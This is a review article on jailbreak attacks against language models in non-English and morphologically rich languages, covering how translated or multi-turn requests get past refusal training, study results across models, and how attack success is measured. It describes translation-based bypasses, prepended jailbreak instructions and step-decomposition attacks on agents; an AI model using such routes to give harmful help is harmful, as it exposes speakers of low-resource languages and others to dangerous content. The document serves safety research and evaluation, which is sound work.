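# Jailbreak attacks on language models in morphologically rich and non-English languages

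## Jailbreaks, safety training and word structure

Large language models sometimes refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in another language. Researchers began documenting this in 2023 by machine-translating English test requests and sending them to commercial models. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that safety behaviour learned in English does not carry over reliably to other languages, especially those with little training text. Many of these languages also build words differently from English, and some use a different script, so a failure in one of them does not show which difference is responsible.

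### Refusal and how it fails

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it copied from the web. After pretraining, it will continue almost any text it receives and has little tendency to refuse. Developers then give it safety training, using example requests paired with good replies. When a request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chat model trains towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Much of the literature calls all of this safety training "safety alignment". Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilingual Blending* that developers have designed most of these methods around a single language, usually English.

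A refusal is a reply that declines to help. Models can also refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. It complicates comparisons between languages, because a model that refused every request in isiZulu would look perfectly safe even though it would be useless to isiZulu speakers.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safety training should make it refuse. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) defines jailbreaks similarly and stresses that the attempt is deliberate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes jailbreaks as exploiting a gap between the developer's intended policy and the model's behaviour under hostile input. Many jailbreaks depend on elaborate wording, long conversations or an automated search for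 strings that work, but changing the language of a request is much simpler.

Weak safety training in a language can contribute both to jailbreaks, which are deliberate, and to harmful answers to ordinary questions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people.

Developers often add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a chat model's inputs or outputs. In a system with both, a harmful request in isiZulu must get past the input guard, the chat model's own refusal behavior, and the output guard. Each has its own training data and can fail in different ways. For example, a guard might miss an unfamiliar word form that the chat model interprets correctly.

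Chat models and the guard models built like them process text as tokens, units that are often smaller than a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units. Şakar (2026) explains in *Morpheus* that the usual tokenizers split text according to corpus statistics, so frequent words stay whole and rarer words break into fragments that need not match any unit of meaning. The average number of tokens per word, called fertility, therefore varies between languages.

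To compare safeguards, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful test requests and compute the attack success rate, the share that the model answers instead of refusing. The rate depends on the rule for deciding whether a reply counts as harmful help, and another language model often applies that rule. Song and colleagues use a similar measure, the "bypass rate", which is the percentage of replies that are unsafe. Their test set has 120 requests, so each additional unsafe reply raises the rate by about 0.8 percentage points. With sets of this size, a gap of two or three points between languages can result from only a few replies.

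### How languages build words

Morphology is the way a language builds words out of smaller meaningful parts, called morphemes. English *houses* has two, *house* and *-s*. Song and colleagues use the traditional division into isolating, fusional and agglutinative languages. In isolating languages, a word typically consists of one morpheme. In fusional languages, one ending carries several grammatical meanings, while in agglutinative languages, each added morpheme has its own meaning. Arabic has a further type, templatic morphology.

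Turkish is the textbook case of agglutination. The phrase "from our houses" is one word, which grows step by step:

- *ev*, "house"
- *ev-ler*, "houses"
- *ev-ler-imiz*, "our houses"
- *ev-ler-imiz-den*, "from our houses"

The suffixes follow a fixed order, which Şakar gives as number, then possessor, then case (the marking that shows a noun's role in the sentence). Replacing *-den* with *-de* turns "from our houses" into "in our houses", and the same chain fits other nouns, so *ellerimizden* means "from our hands". *Turkish nouns*, a short exercise hosted by MIT, has students work out two numbers, four possessors and three case endings. These give one noun 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 forms, counting the options of no possessor and no case ending. The full grammar has more endings, and Şakar puts the total for a single root in the hundreds.

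*A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* compares such morphemes to beads on a string and gives a longer example, *ev-de-ki-ler-den-di-yse-ler*, "if they were from those at home". However, the vowel of a suffix adapts to the vowel before it, so the plural is *-ler* after *ev* but *-lar* after *kitap*, "book".

Polish and Turkish both use inflection, which means changing a word's form to mark case, number, person, tense and the like, but a single Polish ending marks several of these at once. Polish has seven cases and two numbers, and the noun *mapa*, "map", covers the fourteen combinations with ten different forms. The singular forms are *mapa*, *mapy*, *mapie*, *mapę*, *mapą* and *mapo*, and the plural forms are *mapy*, *map*, *mapom*, *mapami* and *mapach*. "With a map" is *mapą* and "with maps" is *mapami*, but no part of either ending means "with" alone, and no part of *-ami*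 means "plural" alone. The noun *klub*, "club", follows a different pattern, so "with a club" is *klubem*. Sometimes the stem changes as well, as when *ręka*, "hand", becomes *ręce*, "hands".

Arabic words interleave a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels and added consonants. The root k-t-b, which is connected with writing, produces *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kātib* ("writer"), *kitāb* ("book"), *kutub* ("books") and *maktab* ("office"). Turkish borrowed *kitap* from *kitāb* but forms the plural by adding *-lar* at the end, while Arabic changes the vowels in the middle. Everyday Arabic spelling leaves out short vowels, so *kataba* and *kutub* are spelled the same.

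isiZulu, one of South Africa's official languages, works at both ends of the word. *VerChol* (2026), a paper on tokenizers for agglutinative languages, lists it among the Bantu languages, which build words as chains of prefixes, a root and suffixes. *Umuntu* is "person" and *abantu* is "people", so the plural shows at the front. The whole sentence "I see you" can be the single word *ngiyakubona*: *ngi-* for "I", *-ya-* for the present tense, *-ku-* for "you", *-bon-* for "see" and a closing vowel.

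Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Benin, mostly uses separate words to express grammatical meanings such as plural and possession. "House" is *ilé* and "our houses" is *àwọn ilé wa*, where *àwọn* marks the plural, *wa* means "our" and the noun doesn't change. *Plural strategies in Yoruba* (Ajiboye, 2010) shows that words such as *púpọ̀*, "many", and *méjì*, "two", can also give a noun a plural reading. In the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical features, Dryer lists Yoruba under "Little affixation" (*Datapoint Yoruba / Prefixing vs. Suffixing in Inflectional Morphology*). But in the same atlas, Bickel and Nichols count six to seven grammatical categories per word on the Yoruba verb (*Datapoint Yoruba / Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*). "Little inflection" therefore describes Yoruba nouns more accurately than the language as a whole.

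Song and colleagues define the morphological types in the standard way, but their table of single languages labels Polish as agglutinative and Romanian as isolating. Linguists class both as fusional, so these labels are worth checking whenever a study sorts its results by them.

### How much text a language has

Resource level is a separate property: how much text in a language is available for training. The usual yardstick is the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Song and colleagues follow an earlier scheme with four levels:

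| Level | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| High | above 1% |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% |
| Low | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Extremely low | below 0.01% |

These percentages are rough. Common Crawl assigns each document a primary language with an automatic detector that recognises 160 languages, so thousands of languages have no figure. The percentages also count documents regardless of length, and developers filter the archive heavily before they train on it. Two languages can both be in the top level, "high-resource", even when one has many times as much text as the other. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

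Neither word structure nor the number of speakers determines a language's resource level. *VerChol* gives about 25 million speakers for the family that includes Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, and about 310 million for the Bantu languages. Both groups form long words by chaining pieces together, yet Finnish and Hungarian have far more text on the web than isiZulu, a Bantu language.

A language with plenty of text does not necessarily get much safety work. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, examined nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, even though Chinese is high-resource by the usual measure. The share of Common Crawl that is in Chinese does not show how many Chinese refusals a given model saw in safety training, and for most commercial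 models that number is not public.

### Four combinations

Since the two properties vary separately, languages exist for every combination of them:

| | Much text for training | Little text for training |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich morphology** | Polish | isiZulu |
| **Little inflection** | English, Chinese | Yoruba |

The rows sort languages by how much their words change form. Linguists class English as fusional, but its nouns have kept very few endings, so it sits beside Chinese. The columns are also relative, and Polish has much less text than English.

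In the table, isiZulu and Yoruba both have little text, so if a safeguard failed far more often in isiZulu, word structure might be the cause. If it failed about equally often in both but rarely in Polish, scarce data would be the better explanation. But every pair of languages differs in more than one respect. Chinese has its own script, while the other four use Latin letters, with extra marks in Polish and Yoruba. Script is therefore an unlikely direct cause of a failure in isiZulu, though it could matter a great deal in Arabic or Amharic. Translation also complicates the comparisons. Researchers usually write their test requests in English and translate them by machine, which tends to work worse where text is scarce, and a model given a garbled request may be answering a different, milder question.

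Rich morphology can also make a shortage of data worse. Suppose a collection of text mentions maps 1,000 times in English and 1,000 times in Polish. If every form were equally common, there would be 500 examples each of *map* and *maps*, but 100 of each of the ten forms of *mapa*. Real text is far less even, and the rarest forms may hardly appear. A model might learn what the forms have in common, in which case the shortage would do little harm, or it might treat some of them almost as unknown words.

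When a safeguard fails in isiZulu, the cause may be the word structure, a lack of data, the script or the translation, and the remedy depends on which it is. More isiZulu examples in safety training would help with a lack of data, but they might do little for a guard model that cannot recognise a word behind its prefixes. If the fault lies in the translated test requests, the first step is to fix the test.

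## Why translated requests get past safety training

A language model's pretraining covers far more languages than its safety training. Pretraining data includes web pages in isiZulu even if the developer did not seek them out, so the model learns to read some isiZulu. But it learns to refuse only from examples the developer deliberately supplies, and most of those are in English. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in isiZulu well enough to answer it, but have had little or no training in refusing requests in that language.

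Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities carry over to a new kind of input but its safety training doesn't. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64, probably because it had picked up the encoding in pretraining, and it answered some harmful requests written that way. They listed translation among the other inputs that might work the same way. They also described a separate failure, competing objectives, in which the wording of a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Such a prompt might tell the model to play a character who never declines, whereas a translated request doesn't need wording of this kind.

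Tests on models before and after safety training fit this explanation. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that base models, which have only been pretrained, produced harmful answers to malicious prompts regardless of the language. The gap between languages appeared after safety training, which suggests that the training reduced harmful answers much more in some languages than in others. Irrelevant replies in low-resource languages, by contrast, were already present in the base models.

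### Where the gap should be widest

Suppose that a model understands a share *u* of the harmful requests in some language, and refuses a share *r* of the ones it understands. Ignoring lucky guesses, the attack success rate is

*u* × (1 − *r*)

In English, both shares are close to 1, so the rate is close to 0. In a language that the model can't read at all, *u* is 0 and so is the rate. Between these extremes, the rate can be much higher. With *u* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3, the model answers 56% of the requests. If *u* drops to 0.2, the rate can't exceed 20% even if the model never refuses anything. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a model reliably refuses harmful requests or that it often fails to understand them, and only counting the garbled and irrelevant replies helps to distinguish the two.

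### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0613) with no other jailbreak wording, then translated the replies back into English and sorted them into answers, refusals and unclear replies. The table gives percentages for seven languages. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the unclear replies.

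| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| isiZulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 75.6 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86.2 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 46.6 |

GPT-4 refused only 24 of the 520 requests in Hmong, fewer than in any other language, but it answered more in isiZulu (276) than in Hmong (150), probably because it understood isiZulu better. The number of responses labelled "unclear" is an imperfect measure of failed understanding. In some of these responses, GPT-4 misread the request, for example by mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. In others, it just translated the request into English, which takes a fair amount of understanding.

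GPT-4 refused least often in Hmong, whose words hardly change form, and more often in isiZulu and Guarani, which build long words out of many parts. Rich morphology therefore can't be necessary for translated requests to get past safety training.

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is a combined success rate for four languages. Yong and colleagues tried each of 520 requests in isiZulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and counted a success if at least one of the four worked. That happened for 411 requests. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been about 84%, so the requests that worked in each language overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Counting this way is realistic because translation is easy and an attacker can keep trying, but the result isn't comparable with a rate for one attempt in one language.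 The same method gave 21.9% for four medium-resource languages and 11.0% for four high-resource ones.

Base64's success rate had fallen to 0.2% by then. Yong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have had specific protection against it, but any such protection didn't extend to isiZulu.

### MultiJail

The same autumn, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a dataset that many later studies reuse. It has 315 harmful English requests, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from a collection that Anthropic's testers produced. Native speakers translated each request into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource).

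Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo-0613) and GPT-4 (the June 2023 version again) in two settings. In the "unintentional" setting the model received only the translated request, as it might from an ordinary user. In the "intentional" setting they put a well-known English jailbreak instruction in front of the translated request. These are the percentages of unsafe replies:

| | ChatGPT, request only | GPT-4, request only | ChatGPT, with jailbreak instruction | GPT-4, with jailbreak instruction |
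|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| High-resource | 4.3 | 3.6 | 81.9 | 40.2 |
| Medium-resource | 11.3 | 4.1 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Low-resource | 14.9 | 10.2 | 79.4 | 44.8 |

Without the jailbreak instruction, both models gave unsafe replies about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. On ChatGPT, most of that difference came from Bengali, where 28.3% of replies were unsafe. Kiswahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%) were below Thai (18.1%), a medium-resource language, and without Bengali the low-resource average would have been lower than the medium-resource one. GPT-4's low-resource average would still have been the highest without Bengali. Resource level therefore predicted the unsafe rate for a group of languages better than for any particular language.

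The jailbreak instruction almost removed the differences between resource levels on ChatGPT. This would be expected if the instruction was the main reason ChatGPT complied, because once a prompt has overcome the model's tendency to refuse, how well that tendency carries over to Thai matters less. When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction too, ChatGPT's average fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspect that the model no longer fully understood the instruction. An elaborate jailbreak requires more understanding than a plain request, so translation weakens it more.

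They also counted a request as a success if any of its nine translations worked, which gave request-only rates of 44.8% for ChatGPT and 27.3% for GPT-4. As with the 79% for GPT-4 on AdvBench, the attacker gets several tries at each request.

### Four African languages on later models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested jailbreaks in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven models from five commercial families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Grok 3 mini. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

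The single-request test used machine translations of MultiJail, keeping only the 47 requests whose translations matched the originals unusually closely when translated back into English. Most of the attempts failed. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight replies) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). Every model had its lowest rate in English. The differences between languages weren't statistically significant (p = 0.089), but 47 requests are too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

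Conversations were far more effective. Marx and Dunaiski started with 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model in English by spreading a harmful aim over several messages. After the same quality filter, 55 remained. They sent the translated messages one at a time, following the script whatever the model replied. In English, the share of conversations that produced harmful replies ranged from 52.7% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Across the models, it ranged from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans, from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili, and from 21.8% to 58.2% in both isiZulu and isiXhosa.

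The languages with the least text were the hardest to attack in, the reverse of the 2023 pattern. Part of the reason is that the collection included only conversations that had already worked in English.

Native speakers then corrected the machine translation of the first message, sent it, and continued the conversation in their own words for up to ten messages. Each language had three testers, except Kiswahili, which had one. The overall average rose from 59.8% to 75.8%.

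| Language | Scripted conversations (%) | Native-speaker testers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, and they have good evidence that it matters. Their translation scores correlated strongly with success (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the score), and the scripted conversations in isiZulu and isiXhosa drew more garbled and unrelated replies. The native-speaker results are weaker evidence. Success rates rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, and this was more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Testers could also respond to what the model said, while the script couldn't. They talked to only three models, which didn't include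 Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant overall, whereas the scripted averages appear to cover all seven. Success rates also varied widely between testers, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu.

The order of the languages has other possible explanations. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share of Common Crawl (0.0095%), so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference between them. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch and has little inflection, while the other three are Bantu languages with long chains of prefixes and suffixes. The models may understand Afrikaans better because of its related languages, its simpler word forms or its better translations, but four languages are too few to tell which.

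### Agents that use tools

A chat model can explain how to do something harmful, but an agent can also carry out parts of the task by calling tools such as a web browser or an email program. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four versions each of 44 harmful tasks, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. In all seven languages, the agents ran on Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, released in late 2025. An automated attacker broke each task into innocent-looking steps and adapted its messages to the agent's replies. It could try up to ten plans, with ten messages each.

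Talokar and colleagues used a hazard ratio to measure how quickly attacks on an agent succeeded. The ratio divides the chance that the next plan succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed, by the same chance for the same task in English. If a new plan has a 10% chance of succeeding in English, a ratio of 1.5 means it has about a 15% chance in the other language.

GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference from English in any language. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu. Five of the eighteen comparisons showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about one. The languages did differ, but not in a consistent direction.

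Poor understanding of a language could have hidden a safety gap here, as it did in Hmong in 2023, so Talokar and colleagues also gave the agents harmless versions of the tasks. Scores were similar across the languages, with GPT-5.1 scoring 77.8 in English and 77.3 in Telugu. Even so, Qwen3-Next's low rate in Telugu was partly due to limited ability. It often called the right tools but used them imperfectly, and the output didn't serve the attacker's purpose.

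This is the best evidence that a language gap can be small in current systems, but it covers a limited range of languages. Urdu and Telugu both have much more text than isiZulu. The attack also resembles MultiJail's intentional setting more than its unintentional one. If the steps of a plan look innocent, even a model that refuses well in English has little reason to refuse, so its English training helps little.

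### What changed after 2023

Models haven't clearly become safer since 2023 against requests that are only translated into Kiswahili. ChatGPT's rate for these requests was 7.94% that year, while six of the seven later models stayed below 10% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 13.0%. Marx and Dunaiski compare their low single-request rates with a 2023 figure of 83.49%, but that was ChatGPT's rate with the English jailbreak instruction added. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) repeat the figure in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*.

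The case for a real fall is stronger in isiZulu. GPT-4 answered 53% of the AdvBench requests in 2023, while no model in Marx and Dunaiski's test exceeded 17.4% on MultiJail. The test sets differ, but the two 2023 studies used the same version of GPT-4 and share five languages, so their results allow a rough comparison of the sets' difficulty. GPT-4's rates on AdvBench and MultiJail were 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali, 3.7% and 3.5% in Arabic, and 2.7% and 3.5% in Chinese. Thai differed more, at 10.4% and 5.1%, and Italian was low in both. Easier requests are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall in isiZulu. Scoring could explain some of it, because Yong and colleagues counted any on-topic engagement, while Marx and Dunaiski looked for harmful information.

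Results also vary widely between models, even those available at the same time. *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) reports attack success rates on translated requests for several leading open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss answered 0.6% of the requests in Albanian, 0.3% in Bengali and none in Chinese, while Olmo-32B answered 25.8%, 25.1% and 3.0%. Olmo-32B's rate in Amharic was only 7.8%, possibly because it reads Amharic too poorly to help, though attack success rates alone can't confirm that. *Minionese* (2026) tested three models, from the Aya, Llama and Qwen families, and found that plain translation still worked substantially better on all of them the lower a language's resource level. The gap that Lemofouet and colleagues describe clearly persists in some open models, but these results don't show that the newest commercial models have it too.

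Better safety training would naturally explain rates near zero in many languages at once, but this is hard to verify from outside, because a model that refuses more readily in every unfamiliar language would produce the same rates. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) may have found this effect in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They compared English and Korean versions of 1,235 harmful tasks, using professional translations, on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' responses were less harmful in Korean. When Lee and colleagues removed the role-play and other jailbreak wording, the closed models were still slightly less harmful in Korean, but the open models were more harmful in Korean than in English.

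The reversal in the open models helps reconcile the older and newer results. Translation can make a plain request more effective because refusal training is weaker in the new language. It may help an elaborate prompt for the same reason, but it also removes some of the wording that made the prompt work in English. Deng and colleagues saw this loss when they translated their jailbreak instruction, and it may also have weakened the scripted conversations in isiZulu. Recent studies rely more on elaborate attacks, which probably explains some of the apparent narrowing of the gap since 2023. An item response analysis, which statistically separates the difficulty of a request from the robustness of a model, also found English prompts more effective on some advanced systems.

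Having a model reason before it answers also seems to reduce harm, but by about the same amount in every language, so it would do little to close any gap between them. The version of Qwen3-Next that reasons first scored 14.5% lower for harmful task completion in English than the version that doesn't, 14.4% lower in Ukrainian and 12.5% lower in Telugu, according to Talokar and colleagues.

Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed the weakness that was easiest to test, single translated requests, and left conversations largely unprotected. They audited public safety datasets in Hausa, Kiswahili and French, and found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in either African language. This fits their suggestion, but they don't claim to have shown a cause. Conversational attacks also work very well in English, which has far more safety data than any other language,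 so a lack of safety data can't be the main reason they succeed.

Models are getting better at reading low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that average translation scores in these languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over the releases it covers. The best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores in high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Better reading helps speakers of low-resource languages, but it also removes an accidental protection. If a model refuses 30% of the harmful requests it understands, and the share it understands rises from 20% to 70%, its attack success rate rises from 14% to 49%. To keep the rate at 14%, the model would have to refuse 80% of the requests it understands. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that larger models could widen the mismatch between ability and safety training unless developers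 extended safety training to keep up.

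## How attack success is measured across languages

To measure an attack success rate in a language such as isiZulu, researchers usually choose harmful requests in English, translate them, collect a model's replies, sometimes translate those back into English, score them and average the scores. An error at any step changes the final percentage, sometimes by more than the difference between languages.

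With one reply to each of *n* requests, the attack success rate is

ASR = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the judge counts the reply to request *i* as a success for the attacker, and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. When researchers allow several tries, they normally set *s*ᵢ to 1 if any try succeeds, as Yong and colleagues did for their combined rate of 79%.

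### Choosing and translating the requests

The English test sets also have faults. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*). If a model handled only this topic badly in Hmong, its attack success rate in that language would rise by up to 4.6 percentage points.

Other requests are harmless or nearly so. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the 315 requests in MultiJail, and it classed 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of these is about how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card. If a judge counts every answer as a safety failure, helpful replies to these requests raise the attack success rate, and over-refusal is scored as safe behavior.

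Translation can change the meaning of a request. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, which native speakers had also translated. The raters found notable problems or worse in 106 of the 945 translations. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". If a model explains how to warm a car, the reply is harmless, but a judge that only checks for refusals will count it as a successful attack, while one that compares it with the original English request will count it as a failure. The same mistake can therefore raise or lower the measured success rate. In this data, badly translated requests tended to get more unsafe replies than expected.

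For most requests, translation quality made little difference. It explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder a request was to handle safely in one language than in another. Marx and Dunaiski found a much stronger link between translation quality and attack success, but they used machine translation into languages such as isiXhosa, where quality probably varied more.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a cheaper check that needs no native speakers. It compares the output of two translation systems and keeps only the requests for which the two versions share enough short sequences of characters. This filtering changed the rates for individual languages by at most 2.4 points. Comparing characters instead of whole words suits a language like Turkish, because *evlerimizde* and *evlerimizden* are different words but share almost all their letters. The check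 can miss a translation mistake that both systems make.

A strict quality filter, such as Marx and Dunaiski's, may also leave shorter or simpler requests than the ones it removes. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the attack success rate.

### Collecting the replies

More tries per request raise the attack success rate, most of all where a model's behaviour is least consistent. Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies to every request and found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. Suppose that a model gives harmful replies 10% of the time in each of two languages. If it always answers the same 10% of requests in the first language, ten tries still give a success rate of 10%. If every try at every request in the second language has an independent 10% chance of working, ten tries give a success rate of about 65%.

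Repeating a request makes at least one success more likely, even in English and without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. Keyword matching counted at least one reply as a success for all 50 requests, and a stricter judge did so for 25. A fair comparison between isiZulu and English therefore uses the same number of tries per request in both languages.

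Garbled replies also need a rule. If 100 requests in Yoruba produce 10 harmful replies, 30 refusals and 60 garbled replies, the attack success rate is:

- 10% if garbled replies count as safe
- 25% if the researchers discard them
- 70% if every reply except a refusal counts as a success

*How I Aligned Your Model* notes that discarding some replies leaves a sample that is not random. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points to the approach in *The Language Barrier*, which reports both the share of replies that are relevant and the share that are harmful.

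*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Human annotators labelled the replies for comprehension as well as for harm and helpfulness. Where comprehension was low, most of the apparent safety came from a failure to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' engagement more than their safety policies did.

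### Translating the replies back

Few research teams have readers for ten languages, so many translate the replies into English before scoring them. Translation software can turn broken Javanese into fluent English, which makes a reply look more useful than it was, or lose the detail that made a reply harmful. It can also word a refusal in a way that a list of English refusal phrases doesn't match, which inflates the measured attack success rate.

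*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* scores replies without translating them, because its judge model was more accurate on the original replies in preliminary tests. The judge must therefore understand each language, so the paper also compares the judge's verdicts with those of native speakers, including Turkish speakers.

### Failing to refuse and giving usable help

The simplest scoring rule searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues show that this rule can be misleading for translation attacks. They translated each of 50 AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, isiZulu and Guarani, sent the translations to three small open models, and took the best of the four results for each request.

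Keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, and a classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%. A judge model that scored answers on how specific and convincing they were gave 2.7% (4 of 150 cases). Of the study's eight kinds of attack, translation ranked first under keyword matching and last under the judge model.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker either.

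The 2.7% isn't a good general estimate of how well translation works, because the three models probably read Hmong and Guarani poorly and Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their judge model against human labels.

The judge model followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues designed to measure how useful a reply is to an attacker. Its score for one reply is

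(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

*Refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A reply rated 2 and 4 has rescaled values of 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales.

Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with the median ratings of five people on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. When they tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' result that GPT-4 answered 43% of requests in Scots Gaelic, the full replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

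The 43% therefore measures how often GPT-4 engaged with a request, and is only weak evidence of how often it gave usable help. Developers have reason to track both, because models that engage could give more usable help as their Scots Gaelic improves.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure usefulness without having to assess dangerous instructions. They take questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and train or instruct a model to refuse them. They then apply a jailbreak and check whether the answers are correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

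(base accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / base accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's base accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. Base accuracy is measured before the model learns to refuse these questions, and accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 63%, the tax is 30%. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Giving the model many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, while methods that heavily reworded the question reduced it by up to 92%.

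The study tested eight attacks, including translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. It measured base accuracy on the original English questions, so a model that was worse at mathematics in Swahili than in English would show a tax on the Swahili translation even if no jailbreak had been necessary. Testing the original model in Swahili as well would separate this weakness from the effect of the jailbreak.

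### How reliable the judges are

Judge models also make mistakes, and their accuracy can vary by language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compares a judge model with human annotators on 100 replies in each of several Indian languages. The attack success rates from the judge and the annotators differed by 5 percentage points in Hindi, 7 in Marathi and 8 in Bengali, and by at most 9 in any language. For Sarvam-M, one of the models in the study, the attack success rate ranged from 67.3% in Punjabi to 74.7% in Bengali. That difference is about as large as the disagreement between the judge and the annotators, so it may not be real.

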